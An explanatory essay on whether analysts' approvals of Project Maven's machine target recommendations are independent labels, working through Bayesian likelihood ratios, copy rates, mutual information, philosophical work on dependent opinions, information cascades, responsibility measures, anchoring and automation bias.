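# Do analysts' approvals of machine target recommendations count as independent labels?

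## What is an analyst's approval of a machine recommendation, and what would make it an independent label?

Armed forces gather far more imagery than their staff can view. Since 2017 the US Department of Defense has used machine learning to search it, and the software now also proposes targets. It marks an object in a satellite picture or drone feed and assigns it a category such as "tank", and an analyst accepts or rejects the proposal.

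Analysts' accept or reject decisions accumulate in the course of ordinary work, and developers could use them as labelled examples for training and testing image-recognition software. But analysts see the machine's answer before giving their own, so an analyst who agrees because the picture plainly shows a tank leaves the same entry as one who agrees because the word "tank" is on the screen.

Here, a *recommendation* is a machine's proposal that an object or person is a valid target of a stated kind. An *approval* is an analyst's recorded acceptance of a recommendation they have seen.

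### The accept or reject step in Maven

An early exercise shows the sequence in its simplest form. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reviewing satellite images in their command post at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, one summer evening in 2020. An AI program had scanned the same images moments earlier and suggested one target for them to confirm, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers decided the program was right, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher.

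Project Maven is the Pentagon programme behind that software. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that computer-vision models find potential targets in live video and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can pick a detection, compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the interface. The platform has spread quickly, and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

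An analyst approves a machine recommendation early in a longer process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes the steps. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, the analysts pass candidates to decision-makers who choose among them, the choice goes to a firing unit, and analysts then examine the damage. So the person who accepts a recommendation is often not the person who orders the strike. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). That can be true even as people do less in the earlier steps. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix,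 2026) that the system's developers placed humans at six points in their decision loop. With Maven, she says, computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Her count is based on reporting from 2023 and 2024.

The best-known description of the click itself also comes from Manson. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises her account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as candidates appeared, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), quotes slightly different wording from her book, in which an officer described "concurring with the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid staccato". "Concurring" is the stronger word, because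 it requires a view of one's own. We can't tell from either version whether the officer studied each picture. Both rest on one man's recollection, and neither includes a count of how many candidates were wrong. We would expect rapid acceptance from an analyst who had stopped checking, but also from a good analyst looking at a long run of obvious tanks.

GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models (text-generating systems such as Anthropic's Claude) and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures measure capacity, not strikes or approvals. They seem to come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models. By CSIS's account of the book, this official told Manson that language models bring a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold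 increase from computer vision. Manson does not repeat the 5,000 figure in her long interview with Hendrix or in another interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. In the second interview, she makes the narrower claim that the language models do not find targets by computer vision but speed up the processes that lead to a decision. If she is right, much of the gain may come from faster paperwork around a detection, and the fivefold increase does not imply that analysts spend a fifth as long looking at each picture.

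US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS credits Maven with helping, but Manson told Hendrix that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". A commentary in War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average gap between strikes, and it would equal the time for thought only if one person made every decision, one after another. Staff work in parallel, and commanders had presumably chosen some of the targets before the war began. An Army goal that Probasco reports is a better guide to the time available for each approval. Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, where a decision means "choosing and dismissing targets". The 18th Airborne's targeting cell had about twenty people. If a cell of that size shared the thousand decisions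 equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

The US military has not published how long analysts take to approve a recommendation. Manson told Hendrix that, to know whether these decisions are adequately vetted, the public would need to learn how long each one takes and how many sources of information staff use to corroborate a target. Without those numbers, the claims on both sides go further than the evidence supports. CSIS bases its conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" on the fact that the interface lets humans validate the machine's labels. A validation step makes independent judgement possible, but whether analysts exercise it remains an open question.

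### Authorising, scoring, training

An entry in the accept or reject record can serve three purposes, and each one asks something different of the analyst.

The most basic purpose of an approval is to authorise the next step. By approving a candidate, a person with the proper role takes responsibility for passing it on. The approval still authorises that step if the analyst trusted the software completely, much as a signature binds someone who skimmed the contract, even though such trust may be unwise or, in some circumstances, unlawful.

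An evaluator who uses the same entries to score the software is treating each approval as a measurement of whether the software was right. If analysts accepted 950 of 1,000 recommendations, this supports an accuracy figure of 95 per cent only if their approvals depended on what is in the picture. To the extent that the approvals depended on the software's answer, the figure compares the software with its own output.

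Training requires even more of the entries, because the developers use them as examples, with "accepted" standing for "this is a tank" and "rejected" for "this is not", and adjust the next version to reproduce them. The next version is therefore trained to repeat any mistake the analysts approved.

The use of approvals as authorisation is well documented publicly, from Cooper's statement to the Pentagon's own demonstrations of the interface. But no public document has turned up in which the Pentagon, the NGA or a contractor describes measuring Maven's accuracy against analysts' clicks. That absence is weak evidence about what they do in private, because the programme's budget is classified, by Kraus's account, and the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. They probably could make the measurement, since people told Manson that the system tags every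 piece of data so that an investigator could trace everything afterwards.

The published measures of success concern speed and manpower. Probasco reports that the Corps's cell of about twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than two thousand, and that the Corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. She also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who worked with the Corps on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. This way of reporting quality problems relies on conversation and would work without any log of clicks.

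Training is slightly better documented. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, describes a "virtuous data cycle" in which an analyst runs computer vision on an image and then adds a human reading of what it means. The agency structures those observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. This is close to the case at issue, because the observation comes after the machine's output and goes back to the machine. Baker adds that the computer helps analysts know which images to look at, so it influences them before they form a view. But he does not confirm that accept or reject entries serve as training labels. "Observations" may be much richer than a click, and feeding them back could mean retraining a detector or simply storing notes where another program can search them.

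There is firm evidence that Maven's algorithms have been retrained quickly. Manson told Bateman that early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly on snow and tanks, so the Americans gathered new data and had contractors retrain them overnight, using the long column of armour heading for Kyiv. She does not say who labelled those tanks, or whether the labellers could see the old algorithms' predictions.

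### What would make the entry a label, and an independent one

A *label* is a recorded answer, attached to one example, to a fixed question such as "does this picture show a tank?" An analyst's recorded accept or reject fits that definition only loosely, because the question the analyst is answering can change. In the exercises that Probasco describes, staff identify candidates, locate them, filter them down to lawful and valid targets, set priorities and assign weapons. An analyst might reject a recommendation because the object is a lorry, because it is a tank beside a hospital, or because it is a tank that nobody needs to hit today. Only the first reason is evidence that the software misidentified the object, and an evaluator who sees only "rejected" cannot tell which reason applied.

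*Ground truth* is the correct answer that a label is meant to record. In practice, evaluators use some record that stands in for it. Such a record is easy to get on a training range, where the organisers know what they put there. In war, the nearest substitute is often the battle damage assessment, a report on what a strike hit, which Maven can store. These assessments exist only for targets that were struck, and the analyst who writes one may well know what the target was supposed to be.

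*Precision* is the share of the machine's recommendations that are correct. Computing it requires ground truth or a good substitute. Kraus relates that in Maven's first deployment, over Somalia, more than half of the detections were incorrect, so precision was below 50 per cent. The special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Such frequent errors made rejection easy. Users of more accurate software get less practice at rejecting its recommendations.

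A *blind label* is a judgement made from the evidence by someone who has not seen the machine's answer. An *independent label* is one whose errors are unrelated to the machine's errors among cases with the same true answer. A label can be blind without being independent, because the analyst and the machine may still tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Suppose software searches a region for mobile rocket launchers, and the region contains 100 harmless lorries carrying pipes under tarpaulins. The software wrongly flags 20 of the lorries as launchers and correctly ignores the other 80. Three analysts then judge all 100. Any judgment of "launcher" is an error, and what matters is which lorries each analyst gets wrong.

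| Analyst | Errors among the 20 lorries the software flagged | Errors among the 80 it passed over | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works blind, errs for unrelated reasons | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Works blind, misled by the same tarpaulin shapes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Repeats the software's answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first analyst errs on 10 per cent of the lorries whether or not the software erred on them, so those labels are independent, though imperfect. The second analyst is equally accurate overall and never saw the software's output, yet errs on 40 per cent of the lorries that the software got wrong and on 2.5 per cent of the rest, perhaps because the analyst and the software learned from the same blurred photographs. An evaluator who used the second analyst's labels to check the software would miss many of its mistakes, and could not tell this from the analyst's overall accuracy. An evaluator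 who used the third analyst's labels would miss all of them.

If there are also 100 real launchers and the software flags 90 of them, it has made 110 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and its precision is about 82 per cent. The third analyst approves all 110. Ninety of those approvals are correct labels, but they are not independent, because the analyst would also have approved if the vehicle had been a lorry. Independence depends on how often a person and the machine make the same errors over many cases, so nobody can establish it by checking one approval, or even by finding that most approvals were right.

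An approval can still be independent under this definition. An analyst could ignore the yellow box and judge the vehicle for themselves, and their errors might then be unrelated to the machine's. The accept or reject record alone is not enough to establish this, because it lacks half of the comparison in the table. Analysts were never asked to decide on the 80 lorries that the software passed over or the 10 launchers that it missed.

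## How much does an approval tell us if the analyst saw the recommendation first?

Even without data on the objects the software passed over, an evaluator can use the record of accepted and rejected recommendations to ask how much an analyst's approval raises the probability that a recommendation is right. This question is narrower than whether the labels are independent.

What we learn from an approval depends on how much more often the analyst approves right recommendations than wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* of an approval is the approval rate for right recommendations divided by the rate for wrong ones. If the ratio is 10, the analyst is ten times as likely to approve a right recommendation as a wrong one. If it is 1, the analyst is equally likely to approve either, and an evaluator learns nothing from the approval.

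Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the approval = odds before the approval × likelihood ratio of the approval

In an invented example, one in ten of the objects the software scans is a target, and the software flags 90 per cent of the targets and 2.5 per cent of everything else. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 36, which turns odds of 1 to 9 that an object is a target into odds of 4 to 1 for a flagged object, a precision of 0.80. Those odds already include everything the software contributes before anyone reviews the recommendation, so an analyst's approval should count only for what it adds to them.

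Suppose 80 per cent of recommendations are right, and a blind analyst would accept 85 per cent of the right ones and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67. An approval therefore raises the odds that a recommendation is right from 4 to 1 to about 22.7 to 1, a probability of 0.958. The chance that it is wrong falls from one in five to about one in twenty-four.

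The calculation assumes that the analyst's errors are independent of the software's, so that the 15 per cent rate holds even for the objects that fooled the software. If the same shapes mislead both, the blind analyst might accept 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The ratio would then be 2.1, and the probability would reach only about 0.89.

### What copying does to an approval

Now let the analyst see the recommendation first, and suppose that in 80 per cent of cases they just repeat it. In the other 20 per cent they study the picture and judge it exactly as the blind analyst would. The share of repeated answers is the *copy rate*. This analyst approves a right recommendation every time they copy, and 85 per cent of the time when they look:

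0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.97

They approve a wrong recommendation every time they copy, and 15 per cent of the time when they look:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83

The likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.83, or 1.17. An approval therefore moves the odds that the recommendation is right from 4 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.824. It is recorded as "accepted", just like the blind analyst's approval, but it provides almost no evidence that the recommendation is right.

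| Copy rate | Approves if right | Approves if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability right after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.67 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.575 | 1.61 | 0.865 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.824 |
| 0.95 | 0.9925 | 0.9575 | 1.04 | 0.806 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 |

Most of the fall in the likelihood ratio happens by the time the analyst copies half the recommendations. Such an analyst still looks at half the pictures, but the ratio drops from 5.67 to 1.61 because the share of wrong recommendations approved rises from 15 per cent to more than 57 per cent.

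Greater skill helps little if the analyst often copies the recommendation. An analyst who never makes a mistake when they look, but copies 80 per cent of the time, approves every right recommendation and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 0.80 to 0.833. In general, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the copy rate. Raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.95 requires a ratio of 4.75, so even a flawless analyst would have to copy in no more than 21 per cent of cases.

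The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. How often people go along with wrong suggestions has to be measured in experiments, and estimating the rate for a particular group of analysts takes extra data, such as blind labels or planted errors.

### Rejections keep their force

Unlike an approval, a rejection is as reliable from the copying analyst as from the blind one. If 800 of 1,000 recommendations are right and 200 are wrong, the blind analyst rejects 120 of the right ones and 170 of the wrong ones, so 41 per cent of the 290 rejected recommendations are right. The copying analyst looks at only a fifth of each group and rejects 24 right recommendations and 34 wrong ones, so 41 per cent of those 58 are also right.

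Copying has removed four fifths of the rejections from each group and left the mix unchanged. The chance of a rejection is 0.2 × 0.15 when the recommendation is right and 0.2 × 0.85 when it is wrong. The 0.2 cancels, so the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176, at any copy rate below 1. A rejection therefore lowers the probability that the recommendation is right from 0.80 to 0.41. This is because only an analyst who looked can reject in this model, so every rejection reflects a judgement, while most approvals don't.

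An evaluator still loses information, because the copying analyst rejects so few recommendations. That analyst approves 166 of the 200 wrong ones, compared with 30 for the blind analyst.

The asymmetry between approvals and rejections depends on nobody rejecting without looking. Suppose a supervisor, worried about rubber-stamping, sets a quota for rejections, and analysts meet it by rejecting a random 5 per cent of the recommendations they would otherwise have copied. They now reject 7 per cent of the right recommendations and 21 per cent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is one third instead of 0.176, so a rejection lowers the probability that the recommendation is right only to 0.57. The quota makes rejections, the only useful part of the record, less informative, and approvals remain about as weak as before, with a ratio of 1.18.

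The model also assumes that analysts copy at the same rate whether the recommendation is right or wrong, which may not be true. Some people rely on the software when the picture is hard to read, and hard pictures are probably where the software errs most. If analysts copy 75 per cent of right recommendations and 95 per cent of wrong ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.005 and a rejection lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, so neither tells us much. Other analysts do the opposite, copying the software on obvious tanks and looking closely at anything odd. If they copy 85 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones, an approval raises the probability to 0.87 and a rejection lowers it to 0.17. The overall copy rate is 79 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second, so that rate alone does not determine how much an approval or rejection tells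 us.

Analysts who do look may reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to identification. Having seen the word "tank", they may also want stronger evidence before disagreeing than an analyst who hadn't seen it, which would change the 85 and 15 per cent figures.

### The same loss in bits

The likelihood ratio describes one entry at a time. To compare whole records, including both approvals and rejections, an evaluator can use *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the analyst's decision reduces uncertainty about the truth. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a claim with probability *p* of being true, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

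H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A recommendation with a 0.80 chance of being right has an entropy of 0.72 bits. After a blind approval the probability is 0.958 and the entropy drops to 0.25 bits. After a blind rejection the probability is 0.41, which is close to a coin toss, and the entropy rises to 0.98 bits. A rejection leaves the evaluator less certain than before, though better informed, because confidence in the recommendation was partly misplaced. The blind analyst approves 71 per cent of recommendations and rejects 29 per cent, so the average entropy afterwards is

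0.71 × 0.25 + 0.29 × 0.98 = 0.46 bits

If the analyst judges independently, the mutual information between the analyst's decision and whether the recommendation is correct is 0.72 minus 0.46, or about 0.26 bits per recommendation. If the analyst copies the recommendation 80 per cent of the time, the analyst approves 94.2 per cent of recommendations, the entropy after an approval is still 0.67 bits, and the mutual information falls to about 0.03 bits.

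If an analyst studies a fifth of the pictures and copies the machine's recommendation for the rest, the record contains less than a fifth of the information it would contain if the analyst had studied them all. This is because the record doesn't show which approvals were copied. If it did, an evaluator could set those aside and recover the full fifth, about 0.05 bits.

At a copy rate of 1, the analyst approves every recommendation, so the mutual information is zero. After an approval, the probability that the recommendation is correct is still 0.80, and the entropy is still 0.72 bits. The evaluator learns nothing from the approvals however accurate the software is, even at a precision of 0.99, when nearly all of them would be correct.

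### The follower who would agree anyway

Philosophers have studied the same problem with people in place of software. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many other experts support each side. One of his test cases is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule. A novice has taken account of expert X's belief in a hypothesis and then learns that Y believes it too. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is X's ratio multiplied by a second factor. That factor is the probability that Y agrees with X when the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's belief adds nothing. If X is the software and Y is the analyst, this factor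 is the likelihood ratio of an approval. In the example above, the software's flag had a ratio of 36. The combined ratio is 204 if the analyst approves without seeing the recommendation, 42 if the copy rate is 0.8, and still 36 if the copy rate is 1.

Goldman then extends the point to people who don't always follow. Y might agree with X only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, and still add no evidence, as long as the rate is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An analyst who rejects 60 per cent of recommendations at random is therefore no better a source than one who accepts them all, and a low approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is judging the pictures.

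For Y's agreement to count, Goldman requires that Y be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. He calls this partial conditional independence. The independent label defined earlier corresponds to full conditional independence, a stricter condition than he needs, in which X and Y agree only because both respond to the truth. He describes two ways Y could satisfy the weaker condition. Y might reach a judgment without relying on X, as a second eyewitness would. Or Y might hear X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree after finding that they fail. An analyst does the latter when they see "launcher" on the screen, check whether the object could be a lorry carrying pipes, and decide that it couldn't. Their approval adds evidence even though they saw the recommendation first.

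Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses an exam example to explain the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's reply to this argument. Anna gives one answer to a logic problem, Beth gives the opposite answer, and Chad copies Beth. It seems obvious that Chad's answer should not count as a second vote for Beth's. Lackey replies that this depends on how Chad copied. If he double-checked Beth's working, or at least made sure she was a good logician before relying on her, his agreement is worth something. If he copied her without thought, his agreement is worth nothing, but this is because he is an irrational source, so no special principle about dependent opinions is needed.

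Lackey also argues that a second opinion can add evidence even if it relies on the same source as the first. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese overview of the debate, gives the example of two specialists who read the same new book and separately come to accept its claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one, because each specialist judged the book using their own expertise. By the same reasoning, an analyst's approval is not worthless just because the analyst and the software used the same satellite image.

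Barnett accepts much of this but thinks the principle survives. In his counterexample, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how the birds strut, and one woman judges it by their head movements. Both rules are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The woman judges a bird female and the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should be evenly split, although every judge is rational and none copied another. The millions count as one opinion because the onlooker could have predicted that they would all agree. On his account, a second opinion depends completely on the first, and adds nothing, if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

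If Chad always keeps the answer he stole from Beth after checking it, his agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Barnett also considers a Chad who catches and corrects half of Beth's mistakes. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.83 to 0.91. If he had worked alone with the same accuracy as Beth, his agreement would raise it to 0.96 on Barnett's figures.

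The version in which Chad vets Beth in advance has a direct counterpart in targeting. An analyst might test the software for a month, find it reliable, and then accept its recommendations without studying them. The analyst's trust is evidence that the software is good. But the next thousand approvals add no further evidence for an evaluator who knows about that trust and could have predicted every one, even though a log would make them look like a thousand separate confirmations.

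An opinion can be unpredictable and still not be useful. Barnett imagines someone called Chad who rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer on a six, and copies her answer otherwise. Nobody can predict with certainty what he will write, but anyone who knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, if an analyst rejects recommendations at random to fill a quota, neither the rejections nor the approvals add any information about the targets.

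Barnett also argues that we should assess each opinion separately, not the person who holds it. In one of his cases, Chad copies Beth when she is most confident and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. If analysts treat software that displays a confidence score the same way, only their approvals of low-confidence recommendations are their own judgements, and the rest are copies. Applying one average copy rate to the whole log would then give too little weight to the low-confidence approvals and too much to the others.

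Barnett points out that agreement between two people with complementary skills can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the two may hardly ever make the same mistake. If the analyst is good at identifying the objects that confuse the software, and approves 5 per cent of the wrong recommendations instead of 15, the ratio is 17 and an approval raises the probability that the recommendation is correct from 0.80 to 0.986.

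### Analysts who look and still defer

The philosopher David Coady objects to Goldman more directly. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that dependent opinions can add evidence. He still thinks Goldman's principle points to an important truth, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades.

An *information cascade* occurs when a person's best choice is the same whatever their own information suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people did but not their clues. Ann adopts because her clue is favourable. Bob also adopts. Carol's clue is unfavourable,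 but she infers that Ann's was favourable and that Bob's probably was too, so her best choice is still to adopt. Because she would have adopted with either clue, her action reveals nothing about her clue to the people after her, who all face the same decision she did.

An analyst reviewing recommendations from good software can end up in Carol's position. Suppose the precision is 0.90 and the analyst's own reading has the same 85 and 15 per cent rates as before. If the analyst studies the picture and thinks it shows a lorry, the odds that the recommendation is right fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which is still a 61 per cent chance. An analyst who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve it, and should approve every recommendation whenever the precision is above 0.85. The copy model would then give a copy rate of 1, even though the analyst looked at every picture and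 was neither lazy nor overawed.

This result depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrong approval is ten times worse than a wrong rejection, the analyst should approve only when the odds that the recommendation is correct are better than 10 to 1. They would then keep rejecting some recommendations based on their own reading until the software's precision passed about 98 per cent. Approvals therefore carry more information when analysts fear false approvals, and less as the software improves.

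In a cascade, an approval doesn't show all the information the analyst has. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast their main case with one in which people can also see each other's private clues. The shared evidence then keeps growing, and people eventually settle on the right choice. The equivalent in a reviewer's interface would be a separate entry for what the analyst saw in the picture, made before the entry for their decision. An analyst who wrote "looks like a lorry, approved because the software is usually right" would have authorised the target and also supplied a usable label, although seeing the recommendation first may have biased their reading towards it.

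*Information Cascades and Social Learning* also reports a finding by Callander and Hörner about when to follow the minority. Suppose some diners are locals who know whether a restaurant is good and the rest are tourists who are mostly guessing. A newcomer who sees only that two people went in and one stayed away does best to stay away too, because the person who stayed away is probably a local. A lone rejection among many approvals may similarly deserve extra weight if analysts differ a great deal in what they know and the dissenter was free to choose.

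### Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have used the same mathematics to ask how much of an outcome is due to the human. Their model, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply to a weapon system, compares two quantities. One is the entropy of the outcome, for instance whether the system engages an object. The other is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. Their measure is the remaining entropy as a share of the total:

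responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's answer) / H(outcome)

The measure of the operator's responsibility is 0 if the machine's answer fully determines the outcome and 1 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator goes along with it 95 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.29 bits remain once the machine's answer is known, so the operator's responsibility is 29 per cent.

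In their worked case, 20 per cent of objects are targets, and the operator makes the final decision on every object, including those the machine did not flag. Human responsibility depends mainly on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from look-alikes. This sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a target and the average for a look-alike. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, human responsibility falls below 20 per cent, and when it is more than triple, responsibility is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, responsibility is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor. Responsibility rises if the human and the designers weigh errors very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, it goes from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per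 cent once their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

These numbers describe an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and combines the evidence perfectly, so low responsibility in the model results from good reasoning, as in the cascade. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because it may add a person who is accountable for outcomes they barely affect. That conclusion follows for the systems they model, in which the human and the machine draw on uncorrelated information, such as an optical image and a radio signature. An analyst who looks at the same picture as the software has less to add, so their responsibility is probably lower still. Real operators may also trust a machine more or less than they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer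 and Meyer (2019) examine whether the model predicts what people actually do.

Responsibility in this sense does not measure how informative a decision is about the truth. An operator who overrides the machine at random in 5 per cent of cases has the same 29 per cent responsibility as one whose overrides catch its mistakes, but only the second operator's decisions help anyone find out whether the machine was right. The mutual information between the decision and the truth distinguishes the two operators, but calculating it requires ground truth, which Douer and Meyer's measure does not need.

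Their measure also can't be computed meaningfully from an accept or reject record alone. Every entry in such a record has the same machine answer, "target", so knowing that answer removes no uncertainty about the analyst's decision. The formula therefore gives a responsibility of 100 per cent to anyone who has rejected even one recommendation. An evaluator would also need the analyst's decisions on objects that the software passed over. A later paper by Douer and Meyer (2023), *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposes measures for a single past decision, including the human's unique contribution to the information behind it. For an approval that led to a strike, that contribution would be whatever information the analyst's own look added to the software's flag.

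## Why do people tend to approve what a machine has suggested?

The copy rate divides approvals into those that repeat the software's answer and those the analyst would have made anyway, but real approvals don't divide so neatly. An analyst might study the picture and still be influenced by the label on the screen, or might not study it at all because other work is waiting. An analyst might also have concluded, correctly, that the software is more accurate. The value of the approval as evidence depends on which of these happened.

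### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by asking people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and people said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number before giving an estimate. For the African countries, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

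Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion beyond the weight it deserves. Nobody in that experiment had a reason to believe the wheel, so its whole effect was anchoring, and a 55-point gap between the starting numbers led to a 20-point gap between the estimates. Software that is right four times in five deserves some weight, so an analyst who moves towards its answer may be reasoning well.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the value in front of them and stop adjusting too soon. They also argue that the form of a question can supply the starting point. Someone asked to judge a stated value may start from that value, rather than from their own best estimate as they would if asked to name one. A recommendation with accept and reject buttons is closer to asking someone to judge a stated value than to asking "What is this vehicle?"

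The comparison with targeting is loose, because an estimate can move part of the way towards an anchor and a category can't. But a label can change how much evidence the analyst wants before disagreeing. The blind analyst in the earlier example accepted 85 per cent of right recommendations and 15 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose the label makes the same analyst easier to satisfy, without changing how well they read pictures, so that they accept 94 and 30 per cent. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3.1 and raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a blind approval. A rejection lowers it from 0.80 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 for a blind rejection. Copying left rejections as informative as before, but this kind of anchoring makes each one stronger evidence that the recommendation is wrong, because the analyst now rejects only when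 the picture clearly contradicts the label.

A label can also change what the analyst looks for, and that probably does more damage. An analyst who has read "launcher" may check for a long tube on a heavy chassis, but a lorry carrying pipes under a tarpaulin can look the same. An analyst with no label in mind has more reason to notice details that rule out a launcher. If the narrower search raised the share of wrong recommendations that analysts accept to 50 per cent, the ratio would fall to 1.9 and an approval would raise the probability only to 0.88.

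Expectations can alter what people believe they saw. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios that gave them chances to make automation-related errors in airline-style "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. When the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An analyst who explains an approval afterwards might likewise list features that were not in the picture.

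### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is over-reliance on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trace the term to a 1996 paper by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Unlike anchoring, which even a random number can cause, automation bias requires a device that normally does part of the job.

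Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* happens when someone follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem because the software did not report it. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations can contain only commission errors, because it has no entries for what the software missed.

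Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both kinds in 1999, and Skitka appears to describe the same study in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed an average of 0.18.

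The trade magazine article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) took the result as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but the rest of the data are more mixed. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for students without it, and they also did better over all 100 events. Relying on the aid helped on average but failed where the aid failed, and those are the cases for which an evaluator needs a human label. The students put the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so they had not simply believed it to be perfect. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

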